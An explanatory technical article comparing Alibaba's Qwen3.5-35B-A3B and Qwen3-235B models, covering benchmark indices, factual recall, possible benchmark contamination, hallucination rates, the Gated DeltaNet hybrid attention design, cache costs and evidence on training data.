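Most of these results are close. The vending test shows a larger gap, although neither Alibaba model ran the business well. Each model starts with $500, and after a simulated year Flash had roughly that much left, while the 235B model had lost all of it. The best model in Epoch AI's data finished with $16,843.

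The two remaining large differences are that Flash solved about twice as many game puzzles and the 235B model recalled twice as many facts.

### Why the two indices disagree

Part of the answer is arithmetic. Artificial Analysis averages scores, so a lead of 36 points on one test goes straight into the total. Epoch AI instead estimates one underlying ability for each model, much as an IQ test does. For each benchmark it fits an S-shaped curve that links ability to the expected score. In its basic form the curve is

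expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*))),

where *C* is the model's ability, *D* the difficulty of the benchmark and *a* how steeply scores rise with ability. Epoch AI fits all these numbers together, from the results of many models on many tests.

On such a curve, the size of a gain or loss depends on the change in the odds of a right answer, the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. Rising from 9 to 20 percent on the game puzzles multiplies the odds by about 2.5, while falling from 40 to 20 percent on SimpleQA Verified divides them by about 2.7. If both tests count toward the index and have similarly steep curves, the new model's largest gain and largest loss nearly cancel out.

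The choice of tests probably matters even more. Epoch AI's pages for the two models list no results on τ²-Bench or IFBench, which account for much of the 35B model's lead elsewhere. Artificial Analysis uses its own test of factual knowledge instead of SimpleQA Verified, and the two models' scores are much closer on it.

Epoch AI also bases its scores for the two models on partly different tests. Its page for the Thinking version includes results on long stories, forecasting and unusual machine-learning tasks, and the page for Flash lists none of these. The method allows for such gaps by estimating each test's difficulty from the results of the models that took it, but a one-point difference is still weak evidence that one model is better.

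Which index is more useful depends on what the model will be used for. The tests that Artificial Analysis included are relevant to a company that wants an agent to follow a policy and operate software. Epoch AI's index is more relevant to someone who wants the model to answer questions without a search engine, but for that purpose the SimpleQA Verified result alone is more informative than either average.

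### The gap in factual recall

SimpleQA Verified has 1,000 short questions, each with one checkable answer, such as a date or a name. With that many questions, the 235B model's 20-point lead is about ten standard errors, which makes it that model's clearest win in any of these tests.

As with the knowledge tests in Alibaba's tables, one possible cause is that the 35B model has less room for facts. A model can't deduce a minor politician's birthday, so it has to store it, and each additional birthday takes up more space. But it can learn a method for solving equations once and apply it to any number of problems.

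In *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.3*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured how much factual knowledge language models can store. They trained small models on made-up biographies, whose information content they could calculate exactly, and checked how much the models had retained. With enough repetition, the models stored about 2 bits per parameter, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. By this rule, the 35B model could hold at most about 70 billion bits and the 235B model about 470 billion. Real models may store much less, because most facts appear only a few times in the training data. When each biography appeared 100 times instead of 1,000, capacity fell to about 1 bit per parameter.

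They also tested mixture-of-experts models. A dense model stored only about 1.3 times as much factual knowledge as a 32-expert model of the same total size, although the 32-expert model used less than a tenth of its parameters on each token. So total parameters seem to matter much more than active ones for storing facts.

Scores within the Qwen3.5 family fit this account. In *AA-Omniscience* (2025), Jackson, Keating and colleagues at Artificial Analysis introduced a test of factual knowledge in fields such as law, health and software engineering. It has 6,000 questions, which an AI system wrote from academic and industry sources. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* gives these shares of right answers for the Qwen3.5 models in thinking mode, as of early March 2026:

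| Qwen3.5 model | Total parameters (billions) | Active parameters (billions) | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 4 | 4 | 12.8% |
| 9B | 9 | 9 | 14.7% |
| 27B | 27 | 27 | 21.0% |
| 35B-A3B | 35 | 3 | 20.5% |
| 122B-A10B | 122 | 10 | 24.7% |
| 397B-A17B | 397 | 17 | 31.4% |

Accuracy rises with total size, with one very small exception. The 35B model has fewer active parameters than the 4B model but is far more accurate. It is almost exactly as accurate as the dense 27B model, which fits the factor of 1.3, since 35 divided by 1.3 is about 27. The close match is probably luck, because these models are so different from the ones Allen-Zhu and Li trained, but the difference is in the direction they found. Artificial Analysis (2025) earlier suggested that size might also explain why xAI's Grok 4, with a reported 3 trillion parameters, was then the most accurate model on the test.

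Alibaba's older Qwen3-30B-A3B-2507, which is similar in size to the 35B model, answered 16.2 percent of the questions correctly in thinking mode. The 35B model scored 20.5 percent and the 235B Thinking model 23.1 percent, so the new model closes more than half of the gap. Alibaba therefore got noticeably more knowledge into a model of about the same size, presumably through better or longer pretraining. The remaining gap of 2.6 points is about three and a half standard errors, so the larger model does know more, but not by much. The 35B model is level with the 235B vision model, which scored 20.8 percent.

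The 235B Thinking model scores twice as high as the 35B model on one test of knowledge and about an eighth higher on the other, so the difference in storage space can't easily explain both gaps.

### Was the older model trained for SimpleQA?

The history of the 235B model suggests a reason for the difference. SimpleQA Verified is a cleaned-up selection from SimpleQA, which OpenAI published with its answers in 2024. Alibaba's model card for the July 2025 Instruct version lists a SimpleQA score of 54.3 percent, up from 12.2 percent for the original April model in non-thinking mode. Both versions have 235 billion parameters, so added parameters can't have caused the jump.

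Artificial Analysis found no comparable gain in general knowledge. On AA-Omniscience, the April model without thinking got 18.2 percent right and the July Instruct version 16.8. The July version declined more questions, which lowers its score, but among the questions each version tried, the share of right answers still rose only from 20 to 22 percent. Artificial Analysis has released only a small part of the questions, so a company would find it hard to train on them, deliberately or by accident.

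Alibaba may have added a lot of training material about the kinds of facts SimpleQA tests, such as encyclopedia entries on obscure people. That would be legitimate, and useful to people who ask about such facts. Or the test questions themselves may have got into the training data. The scores fit either explanation. In both cases, if the two July versions shared their training data, some of the 40 percent that Epoch AI measured for the Thinking version probably reflects the same change. The 20-point gap would then overstate how much the 35B model lost by being smaller.

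The 35B model's 20 percent on SimpleQA Verified is not especially poor either. An open-weight model that Google DeepMind released in April 2026 has the same ECI from Epoch AI, 144, and scored 10 percent on the test.

### Contamination in Qwen models

The evidence of contamination is stronger for an earlier generation, Qwen2.5. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60 percent of the text of each problem in MATH-500, a popular mathematics test. The model completed the rest word for word in 54.6 percent of cases, compared with 3.8 percent for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. The Qwen model's rate fell to zero on problems that appeared after Qwen2.5's release. Its training data almost certainly included many of the MATH-500 problems.

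Alibaba reported that the July 2025 Instruct version of Qwen3-235B-A22B scored 41.8 percent on ARC-AGI-1, a test in which a model infers the rule behind changes in coloured grids. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, could not reproduce that score, and Epoch AI lists 11 percent. Contamination could explain the gap, but so could differences in prompts or the choice of puzzles, which can change results a great deal. Alibaba's higher score favoured the older model, which the 35B model is now said to outperform.

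Contamination could distort the comparison in either direction, since the older model's scores may also be inflated. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models tune them more heavily for benchmarks than other developers do, and warns that its index may overrate such models. Both Qwen models are open-weight, so that bias would at least partly cancel out.

The best safeguard is a test that the developer could not have seen. Of the tests with measured results for both models, AA-Omniscience comes closest to this, and the 35B model scores slightly lower on it. The October version of the Intelligence Index also includes a private test of office work, but the 35B model's score on it is still an estimate. The 35B model's biggest measured gains are on τ²-Bench and IFBench, public tests that Alibaba had months to prepare it for.

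Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.5 small models* (2026) reports that the dense 9B model scored 32 on the early 2026 index, which also puts it above the 235B Thinking model. But it answered 14.7 percent of the AA-Omniscience questions correctly, while the 235B Thinking model answered 23.1 percent. A model can evidently score higher than a much larger one on this index while having much less factual knowledge, so a higher score doesn't make it a full replacement.

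### Wrong answers and admitted ignorance

A model that lacks a fact can still be reliable if it admits this. AA-Omniscience therefore also measures how often a model answers wrongly when it should have declined. Artificial Analysis calls this the hallucination rate and defines it as

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted).

Right answers don't enter into it. The rate for the 35B model is 84.0 percent and for the 235B Thinking model 89.2. (A few weeks earlier, Artificial Analysis had given the older model 22 percent accuracy and a rate of 90 percent, so its figures move slightly over time.) Out of every 100 questions, the models' answers divide up as follows:

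| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or declined | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35B model, thinking | 20 | 67 | 13 | −46 |
| 235B Thinking | 23 | 69 | 8 | −46 |
| 235B Instruct | 17 | 59 | 24 | −42 |
| 235B vision model, thinking | 21 | 65 | 14 | −45 |

The last column uses unrounded figures and corresponds to the overall AA-Omniscience score, which adds points for right answers, subtracts points for wrong ones and doesn't count the rest. The 35B model answers slightly fewer questions correctly but declines to answer slightly more often, so the two thinking models are level.

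Both are bad in absolute terms. When the 35B model can't answer a question correctly, it makes up an answer about five times out of six. The Instruct version gets the best overall score of the four because it declines to answer more often, although it gives the fewest right answers. A small model could in principle make up for its limited memory by declining questions it would get wrong, but Alibaba has so far made only modest progress on that. A search engine would help with missing facts, but only if the model could tell when to search.

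### Human votes

Arena is a public website that rates models by human votes, whereas benchmarks check answers against a key or with a program. Users ask a question, see answers from two unnamed models, and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into chess-style ratings, in which a 400-point gap means that voters should prefer the higher-rated model about ten times out of eleven. The questions are hard to train on directly because users keep writing new ones.

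Epoch AI lists a rating of 1238 for Qwen3.5-Flash on coding questions but none for the 235B Thinking model, so these ratings can't show whether people prefer the 35B model to its predecessor. The Google DeepMind model from April 2026 is rated 1364. By the rating formula, voters should choose its answer over Flash's about two times out of three, even though both models have an ECI of 144. Models with equal benchmark totals can evidently differ clearly in how much users like their answers.

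## How the newer architecture works and what controlled experiments show

In Alibaba's tables and the outside tests, the 35B model ranges from level with the 235B Thinking model to clearly ahead of it, except in factual recall. Even a tie is surprising for a model that needs a seventh of the computation per token. Alibaba named architecture first among the causes, and the two designs differ a lot. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) gives the layout of the 235B text model, and Alibaba's model card gives that of the 35B model.

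| | 235B text model | 35B model |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 94 | 40 |
| Arrangement | Attention in every layer | Ten groups of three Gated DeltaNet layers and one gated attention layer |
| Query heads per attention layer | 64 | 16 |
| Key-value heads per attention layer | 4 | 2 |
| Size of an attention head | 128 | 256 |
| Heads per Gated DeltaNet layer | – | 16 for queries and keys, 32 for values, all of size 128 |
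| Experts per layer | 128 | 256 |
| Experts used per token | 8 | 8, plus 1 shared |

The technical report describes the April 2025 model. The July versions have the same total and active parameter counts, so they very probably kept this layout.

Each layer in both models has two parts. The first brings in information from earlier tokens, and the second, the experts, processes the result. Most of the change is in the first part, where the 35B model uses attention in only ten of its 40 layers, or one in four. The model cards for the 4B and flagship Qwen3.5 models show the same ratio, so the Qwen team adopted it for both small and large models in the series.

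### Attention and its growing cache

For each token, an attention layer computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. Roughly, the query describes the information that would help at this point, the key describes the information the token can provide, and the value holds that information. In "Anna lost her ticket", the query for "her" should match the key for "Anna".

The layer compares the current query *q* with the key *k*ᵢ of every token so far, turns the results into weights that add up to 1, and uses those weights to average the values *v*ᵢ:

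output = Σᵢ *w*ᵢ*v*ᵢ, where *w*ᵢ = e^(*q*·*k*ᵢ/√*d*) / Σⱼ e^(*q*·*k*ⱼ/√*d*).

Here *d* is the length of the query, and *q*·*k*ᵢ multiplies the corresponding entries of the two lists and adds up the products. A close match gives a high number, and the exponential makes the best matches stand out. Each layer runs many of these look-ups in parallel, in units called heads.

Every later token needs the same keys and values, so the machine stores them in the key-value cache instead of recomputing them. Each token adds a fixed amount to the cache and to the number of comparisons the next token requires, so a text twice as long takes about four times as many comparisons in total. Both models save some memory by letting groups of query heads share one set of keys and values, which is why the table lists so few key-value heads.

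### How Gated DeltaNet updates a fixed-size memory

Each head in a Gated DeltaNet layer uses a table of numbers as its memory, updating it at every token instead of storing tokens individually. The table stays the same size however long the text gets. *Gated Delta Networks* (Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh, 2024) combines two earlier designs in this layer, taking from Mamba2 the ability to fade the whole memory quickly and from DeltaNet the ability to correct a single entry. Neither earlier design could do both.

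The Qwen team sets out the rule as four steps in *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026), a paper on a later model with the same kind of layer:

1. Fade the old memory: *R*ₜ = *α*ₜ*S*ₜ₋₁
2. Compare it with the new value: *e*ₜ = *v*ₜ − *R*ₜᵀ*k*ₜ
3. Write the correction: *S*ₜ = *R*ₜ + *β*ₜ*k*ₜ*e*ₜᵀ
4. Read the output: *y*ₜ = *S*ₜᵀ*q*ₜ

*S*ₜ is the memory after token number *t*, and *R*ₜ is what remains of the previous memory after fading. The query *q*ₜ, key *k*ₜ and value *v*ₜ play the same roles as in attention, and the layer scales each key to length 1. *R*ₜᵀ*k*ₜ is the value the memory currently holds for this key, and *e*ₜ is the error in that value. (The raised T swaps a table's rows and columns.) The product *k*ₜ*e*ₜᵀ spreads the correction over the table in proportion to the key, and *y*ₜ is the output. The layer computes two gates, *α*ₜ and *β*ₜ, from the current token,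 each a number between 0 and 1. *α*ₜ sets how much of the old memory to keep, and *β*ₜ sets how much of the error to correct.

Suppose a text mentions people's locker numbers. To keep the arithmetic simple, each key has two numbers and each value has one, so the whole memory is a pair of numbers. Anna's key is (1, 0) and Ben's is (0, 1). The example uses gate values of exactly 0 and 1, though in practice the gates only approach these limits.

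| Text | *α* | *β* | New value | Value in memory | Error | Memory afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna has locker 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 4 | (4, 0) |
| Ben has locker 6 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 0 | 6 | (4, 6) |
| Anna moves to locker 10 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 4 | 6 | (10, 6) |
| A new chapter begins | 0.1 | 0 | – | – | – | (1, 0.6) |

When Anna moves, the memory still has 4 for her, which is 6 too low, so the layer adds 6 to her entry and leaves Ben's alone. The simplest linear attention layers would have added the new value, 10, to the old one and stored 14. With *β* at 0.5, the layer would have corrected half the error and stored 7. When the new chapter starts, a low *α* fades every entry in the memory at once.

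A problem arises if a third person, Carl, appears before the new chapter. Keys with two numbers have only two fully separate directions, so Carl's key, say (0.6, 0.8), has to overlap with the others. The memory (10, 6) then gives 10.8 for Carl before the text has mentioned his locker. Writing locker 5 for him changes the memory to (6.52, 1.36). This gives the correct number for Carl, but Anna's has dropped from 10 to 6.52 and Ben's from 6 to 1.36.

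Keys in the 35B model have 128 numbers, so each head can store up to 128 associations before they start to interfere with one another. Long documents can easily exceed that. Yang and colleagues hid a random identifier in ordinary essays and asked a 1.3-billion-parameter model with only Gated DeltaNet layers to find it. The model succeeded 87 percent of the time in texts of about 1,000 tokens and 28 percent of the time in texts of about 4,000. This weakness is the main reason for keeping some attention layers, which store the exact keys and values of every token.

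### What long texts cost

The size of the key-value cache follows directly from the layouts. Every attention layer stores a key and a value for each key-value head, and each number usually takes two bytes:

cache per token = 2 × attention layers × key-value heads × head size × 2 bytes.

- 35B model: 2 × 10 × 2 × 256 × 2 = 20,480 bytes, or 20 KiB
- 235B model: 2 × 94 × 4 × 128 × 2 = 192,512 bytes, or 188 KiB

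A KiB is 1,024 bytes, and a GiB is 1,024 × 1,024 KiB. The technical report doesn't give the 235B model's head size, but *Reconstructing Item Characteristic Curves using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) gives 128 for all Qwen3 models. Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3-Next*, which announced an intermediate model, also describes raising the size "from 128 to 256".

The 35B model's cache takes up 5 GiB at 262,144 tokens, the longest text the model accepts without an extension. The 235B model would need 47 GiB for the same text. The 35B model's Gated DeltaNet memories add about 30 MiB, if they also use two bytes per number. This is as much as the cache for roughly 1,500 tokens, and it doesn't grow with the length of the text.

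The hybrid layout accounts for most of this 9.4-fold saving. With attention in all 40 layers, the 35B model would need 80 KiB per token, so the hybrid layout shrinks the cache by a factor of four. The remaining factor of 2.35 comes from having 40 layers instead of 94. The 35B model has half as many key-value heads per attention layer, but each is twice as large, so the cache per attention layer is the same size in both models.

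Each new token also takes more computation as the text gets longer. For each earlier token, a query head does about four operations per unit of head size, two to compare the query with the key and two to add in the value. Across all query heads and attention layers, this is about 164,000 operations per earlier token in the 35B model and 3.1 million in the 235B model. At the end of a 262,144-token text, attention therefore takes 43 billion operations per new token in the 35B model and 807 billion in the 235B model. The parameters add another 6 billion and 44 billion. In total, the 235B model needs about seventeen times as much computation per token as the 35B model at this length, compared with about seven times as much on short texts.

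### The gate on attention

The ten attention layers in the 35B model also differ from those in the 235B model. Each has an output gate, which the Qwen team had tested earlier. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, define it as

*Y*′ = *Y* ⊙ σ(*XW*),

where *Y* is the output of the attention heads, *X* is the layer's input for the current token and *W* is a table of learned parameters. The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. A gate value near 0 switches off that part of the output.

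The gate is useful because attention weights must add up to 1 even when nothing earlier in the text is relevant. Models tend to learn to put the surplus weight on the first token, a pattern called an attention sink. In Qiu and colleagues' tests, the first token received an average of 46.7 percent of all attention without the gate and 4.8 percent with it. The gate also puts a non-linear step between two matrix multiplications that would otherwise amount to a single, more limited one.

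They tested the gate on mixture-of-experts models with 15 billion parameters, 2.5 billion of them active, trained on 400 billion tokens. They gave some comparison models extra parameters elsewhere to check that the gate's benefit didn't come simply from added size. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts unseen text, so lower is better.

| Change | Added parameters (millions) | Perplexity | MMLU (knowledge) | GSM8K (arithmetic) |
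|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 6.026 | 58.8 | 52.9 |
| 16 more query heads | 201 | 5.953 | 58.5 | 53.3 |
| Four more experts | 400 | 5.964 | 58.8 | 52.5 |
| One gate value per head | 1.6 | 5.792 | 60.1 | 54.4 |
| One gate value per output number | 201 | 5.761 | 60.8 | 55.3 |

Adding a gate with 1.6 million parameters improved the model more than adding 400 million parameters of experts, and it increased running time by less than 2 percent. The ablation is well designed and supports a real but small gain of about two points.

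The gain may shrink with longer training. In a dense model with 1.7 billion parameters, the gate lowered perplexity by 0.095 after 400 billion tokens and by 0.050 after 3.5 trillion, although the two comparisons also differed in learning rate and batch size. The gate also makes training more stable, which could matter more. When Qiu and colleagues doubled the learning rate of a deeper model, perplexity rose from 7.4 to 9.2 without the gate and hardly changed with it.

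### Smaller and more numerous experts

The 35B model has twice as many experts per layer as the 235B model. *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts* (2024) introduced a measure for this kind of change called granularity, which is the width of a standard feed-forward layer divided by the width of one expert. Doubling the granularity halves each expert's width and lets the router pick twice as many, so the computation stays the same but the router has more ways to combine experts.

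*The power of fine-grained experts* (2025) illustrates the benefit of smaller experts with texts on three topics in three languages. If each token can use only one expert, the model needs nine, one for every pairing of topic and language. If each token can use two smaller experts, the model needs only six, one for each topic and one for each language. The number of possible combinations also rises steeply with the number of experts. A router can choose 8 experts from 128 in about 1.4 trillion ways, and 8 from 256 in about 410 trillion.

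Using more, smaller experts helps only up to a point. *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) reports experiments that raised the number of experts from 64 to 512 while shrinking each one in proportion, and found that an intermediate size worked best.

In the same experiments, loss (the prediction error minimized in training) kept falling as the share of active experts got smaller, for a fixed amount of training computation. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025), which draws on 446 controlled experiments, adds that the best share of active parameters gets smaller as models grow.

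These findings do little to explain the 35B model's success. They support adding inactive parameters while keeping the number of active ones fixed, but the 35B model has 200 billion fewer total parameters than the 235B model. It is also not much sparser, since both models activate around 9 percent of their parameters. The Qwen3.5 flagship is a lot sparser than the 235B model, activating only about 4 percent, and it is the model Maxime Labonne (2026) means when he makes that comparison in *Qwen3.5: Nobody Agrees on Attention Anymore*.

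### Hybrids against full attention

The most important design question is whether replacing three-quarters of the attention layers makes a model better, worse or only more efficient. Yang and colleagues compared several 1.3-billion-parameter designs, all trained on the same 100 billion tokens.

| Design | Common-sense tests (average) | Finding facts in a given text (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 52.3 | 37.0 |
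| Gated DeltaNet only | 55.3 | 30.6 |
| Gated DeltaNet with sliding-window attention | 56.4 | 39.0 |

The hybrid did best on both. However, it used sliding-window attention, which limits each token to the most recent 2,000 tokens of text. The texts in the fact-finding tests were cut to the same length, so the window worked like full attention. The result supports mixing the two kinds of layer, but it doesn't test the mixture on long texts.

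The published test that comes closest to the 35B model is in the Qwen team's August 2026 paper, *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture*. The team trained three mixture-of-experts models based on the Qwen3.5 design, each with 25 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active. One model used full attention in all 28 layers. The other two used it only in every fourth layer. In the remaining layers, one used Gated DeltaNet and the other used a 128-token sliding window. All three trained on 400 billion tokens of short texts, then 80 billion tokens of longer ones.

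| Test | Subject | Full attention | Sliding-window hybrid | Gated DeltaNet hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Knowledge | 62.7 | 66.3 | 66.3 |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge and reasoning | 37.6 | 40.7 | 42.8 |
| SuperGPQA | Graduate-level knowledge | 21.8 | 22.5 | 23.5 |
| MATH | Contest mathematics | 49.4 | 45.5 | 54.0 |
| GSM8K | Arithmetic problems | 75.1 | 74.2 | 77.1 |
| BBH | Reasoning | 63.8 | 65.9 | 68.7 |
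| MMMLU | Knowledge in many languages | 47.7 | 51.3 | 54.8 |
| EvalPlus | Python programming | 51.0 | 52.1 | 49.7 |
| MultiPL-E | Programming in several languages | 39.7 | 41.9 | 47.5 |
| **Average** | | **49.9** | **51.2** | **53.8** |

The Gated DeltaNet hybrid beat full attention on eight of the nine tests, by 3.9 points on average. That is a substantial gain for a change that also reduces the compute needed to run the model. For comparison, the *Qwen3 Technical Report* gives scores for both the base version of the 235B model and the dense 32B model on eight of these tests, and the 235B model leads by 3.5 points on average. Points are easier to gain at lower scores, though, so the two gaps aren't really equivalent.

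The sliding-window column is a reason for caution. The sliding-window hybrid also beat the full-attention model on seven of the nine tests, even though a layer limited to 128 tokens has strictly less information than a full-attention layer. Restricting attention may help at this scale, or the training settings may have suited the full-attention model less well. Such settings can matter as much as the design. In another of the paper's experiments, on a larger model, changing only the learning rate and batch size raised the average score from 56.4 to 60.6. The team doesn't report tuning these settings separately for each of the three designs.

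Experiments on smaller models also suggest that the advantage depends on scale. *Mixture of Layers with Hybrid Attention* (2026) compares Gated DeltaNet with ordinary attention at four widths. Gated DeltaNet's lead in perplexity shrank from 2.79 at the smallest width to 2.55 and then 1.12 as width increased, and at the largest width attention led by 0.10. In one configuration, the extra parameters in the Gated DeltaNet layers explained about a quarter of their lead. The Qwen team's larger experiment deserves more weight because these models are tiny and the comparison replaces attention with Gated DeltaNet instead of mixing the two as Qwen does.

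The three-to-one ratio seems to be a reasonable compromise, but other ratios can work too. *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (2025) found that at 1.3 billion parameters, a model with 24 Gated DeltaNet layers per attention layer matched one with six HGRN2 layers (another recurrent design) per attention layer. Several other mixtures came within a point. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, reports that a one-to-one ratio wastes cache and a seven-to-one ratio loses recall. It also reports that removing the Gated DeltaNet layers from Qwen3.5 multiplies perplexity by more than 35,000, while removing the attention layers multiplies it by about 82. These figures measure how heavily a trained model relies on each kind of layer, but a model trained without Gated DeltaNet from the start would have learned to do the same work in other ways.

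Better tests are becoming possible. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) compares full attention with six hybrids at equal parameter counts, which required shrinking the Gated DeltaNet heads to a size of 46. *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026) compares hybrids that differ only in their recurrent layers and have 31.6 billion parameters, close to the size of the 35B model. It doesn't include a full-attention version, so it can't settle whether hybrids are better than full attention.

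*ArchSpace* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that companies rarely publish which architectural ideas failed, and offers an open set of reference models with the Qwen3.5 layout. The largest training runs in its main series use 10²⁰ operations. Training a model with 3 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take about 2,700 times as many. No published ablation covers the 35B model.

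### Qwen3-Next, the direct predecessor

The Qwen team first released a model with this layout, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B, in September 2025. It has 80 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, and the same three-to-one pattern and output gates. Each layer has 512 experts and uses ten of them plus a shared one. Alibaba Cloud presented the model as the basis for Qwen3.5.

Qwen3-Next was trained on 15 trillion tokens sampled uniformly from Qwen3's 36 trillion, so its base version shows what the new design could do without better data. According to Alibaba Cloud, it outperformed the dense Qwen3-32B on most tests at 9.3 percent of the training cost, and processed texts of more than 32,000 tokens over ten times as fast.

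Most of that saving in training has little to do with Gated DeltaNet. Using 3 billion active parameters instead of 32 billion, and 15 trillion tokens instead of 36 trillion, would alone cut the computation to about 4 percent. Qwen3-30B-A3B, an older mixture-of-experts model, is a better comparison because it has the same number of active parameters. Alibaba Cloud says Qwen3-Next took less than 80 percent as long to train as that model, but Qwen3-Next trained on only 42 percent as many tokens. If the true figure was close to 80 percent, each token took almost twice as much processor time as in the older model. The saving came from needing fewer tokens, and the 50 billion additional parameters may have reduced that need as much as the new layers did.

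In the summary of its announcement, Alibaba Cloud describes Qwen3-Next as "on par" with the 235B model of July 2025. It makes a slightly weaker claim in the detailed section, where it describes the Instruct version as "nearly matching" its larger counterpart and the Thinking version as coming close.

Benjamin Marie (2026) writes in *Qwen3.5: Scaling Hybrid Attention to 397B Parameters* that Qwen3-Next "wasn't particularly competitive" in practice and did worse than Qwen3-32B, and he notes its shorter training. In his view, Qwen3.5 then proved that Gated DeltaNet scales well. Qwen3.5 does show that a model with mostly Gated DeltaNet layers can be very good. But the Qwen team also changed the data and the post-training, so its success doesn't show that an equally well-trained model with full attention would have been worse.

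Not all laboratories agree with Alibaba. Labonne notes that MiniMax kept full attention for reliability in its M2.5 model, released the same month as Qwen3.5. By November 2026, though, Wang and colleagues were describing hybrids as a mainstream choice.

### How much of the gain the architecture can explain

MMLU-Pro scores give a rough idea of how the gain divides up. The first two are from Qwen's card for the 4B model, and the others are from the 35B model's card.

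| Model in thinking mode | Layout | Total parameters (billions) | Active parameters (billions) | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-2507 | Old | 30 | 3 | 80.9 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B | New | 80 | 3 | 82.7 |
| 235B Thinking | Old | 235 | 22 | 84.4 |
| 35B model | New | 35 | 3 | 85.3 |

Qwen3-Next has the new layer pattern, more parameters and less training data than the old 30B model, and it closed about half of the gap between that model and the 235B model. The 35B model scored 2.6 points higher than Qwen3-Next with the same layer pattern, the same number of active parameters and less than half as many total parameters. The layer pattern can't explain that gain, so most of it presumably came from training. The dense Qwen3.5-9B, which also has the new layer pattern, scored 82.5, almost the same as Qwen3-Next. These scores come from only one test, and the models' post-training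 also differed, but they suggest that the architecture accounts for less than half of the improvement from the old 30B model to the 35B model.

The ablations are compatible with this. They support a gain of a few points at equal training length, measured on base models after a small fraction of a full training run. Such gains don't always remain after post-training. The Qwen team found that removing position information from the attention layers made little difference during pretraining but made the model much more likely to produce endless answers after post-training.

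The evidence that the new layout needs fewer computing resources for long texts is much stronger, because the saving can be calculated from the size of the cache. This saving could also have improved the model indirectly. Reinforcement learning on reasoning and tool use requires a model to generate enormous numbers of long attempts, and the new layout would let Alibaba run more of them on the same hardware. But the hybrid layout also complicated reinforcement learning, since Alibaba Cloud reports having to solve stability and efficiency problems with Qwen3-Next.

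## Training data and distillation

The MMLU-Pro scores of successive Qwen models suggest that the new layer pattern explains less than half of the improvement from Alibaba's old 30B model to the 35B model. Alibaba also credited data quality, which is harder to examine than the architecture because the released files show the model's layout but Alibaba has not released the training data.

### What Alibaba disclosed

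The Qwen3 technical report puts Qwen3's training data at 36 trillion tokens in 119 languages and dialects. Alibaba Cloud's launch post for Qwen3.5 reports 201 languages but gives no token count. It mentions a larger scale of "visual-text tokens", which could mean more material with images or more data of every kind. It also says the team's low-precision training system scales "stably to tens of trillions of tokens". This is weak evidence that the total is of the same order as Qwen3's, because it describes the training system and not the data used for a particular model. The 35B model may have been trained on more or fewer tokens than the other Qwen3.5 models.

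The launch post promised a technical report. Alibaba has since published reports on related models, and *Qwen3.8-Omni* (2026) cites two of them, one on the Qwen3.8-Next architecture and one on Qwen3.5-Omni, which also handles sound. *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) gives about 4 trillion tokens for the main stage of pretraining, nearly half of them audio. But Qwen3.5-Omni started from Qwen3.5's parameters, so this figure excludes the unknown number of tokens used to train Qwen3.5 itself.

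*How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* (Zhang, Tong and colleagues, November 2026) found no token count for Qwen3.8 either and used Qwen3's 36 trillion as a stand-in. The paper also looked for traces of the training data in the parameters. A model stores a list of numbers for every token in its vocabulary, and training tends to move the lists for common tokens further from their starting values. In Qwen3.5-9B, the lists for thirteen byte values that can't occur in valid text still had their starting size. The method roughly estimates how common a token was relative to other tokens, so it can't recover the size of the training set.

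### How well the base models predict new text

Comparing the base models, which have not been post-trained, is the closest available test of the data claim. It excludes the effects of reinforcement learning, but not those of differences in architecture.

Tan, Li and Shen (2026), in *Uncheatable Eval*, measured how well 80 base models predict text published so recently that few of them could have trained on it. They collected 7,000 samples in July 2026, divided equally among 14 categories such as news, fiction, physics papers and Python code. The test works because prediction and compression are closely related. If a model gives the next token a probability of 1/2, an ideal code needs one bit to record it. At a probability of 1/16 it needs four. The compression rate is

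100 × (−Σₜ log₂ *p*ₜ) / (8*n*),

where *p*ₜ is the probability the model gave to token number *t* and *n* is the length of the text in bytes, each of which normally takes 8 bits. Lower is better. Dividing by bytes instead of tokens puts models with different vocabularies on the same scale. The base version of the 35B model scored 6.24 percent, so it needs about half a bit per byte.

The last column below is the gain expected from size alone, since the newer model of each pair is slightly larger. It comes from the curve that Tan and colleagues fitted to all 80 models, 3.200*P*^(−0.290) + 5.328, where *P* is the number of parameters in billions. The column is approximate because they fitted the curve to scores that weight the categories by length, while the table weights them equally.

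| Older base model | Score | Newer base model | Score | Gain | Gain expected from size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6.52 | 35B model | 6.24 | 0.28 | 0.04 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.80 | Qwen3.5-9B | 6.59 | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| Qwen3-4B | 7.15 | Qwen3.5-4B | 6.98 | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 7.75 | Qwen3.5-2B | 7.75 | 0.00 | 0.09 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 8.72 | Qwen3.5-0.8B | 8.62 | 0.10 | 0.30 |

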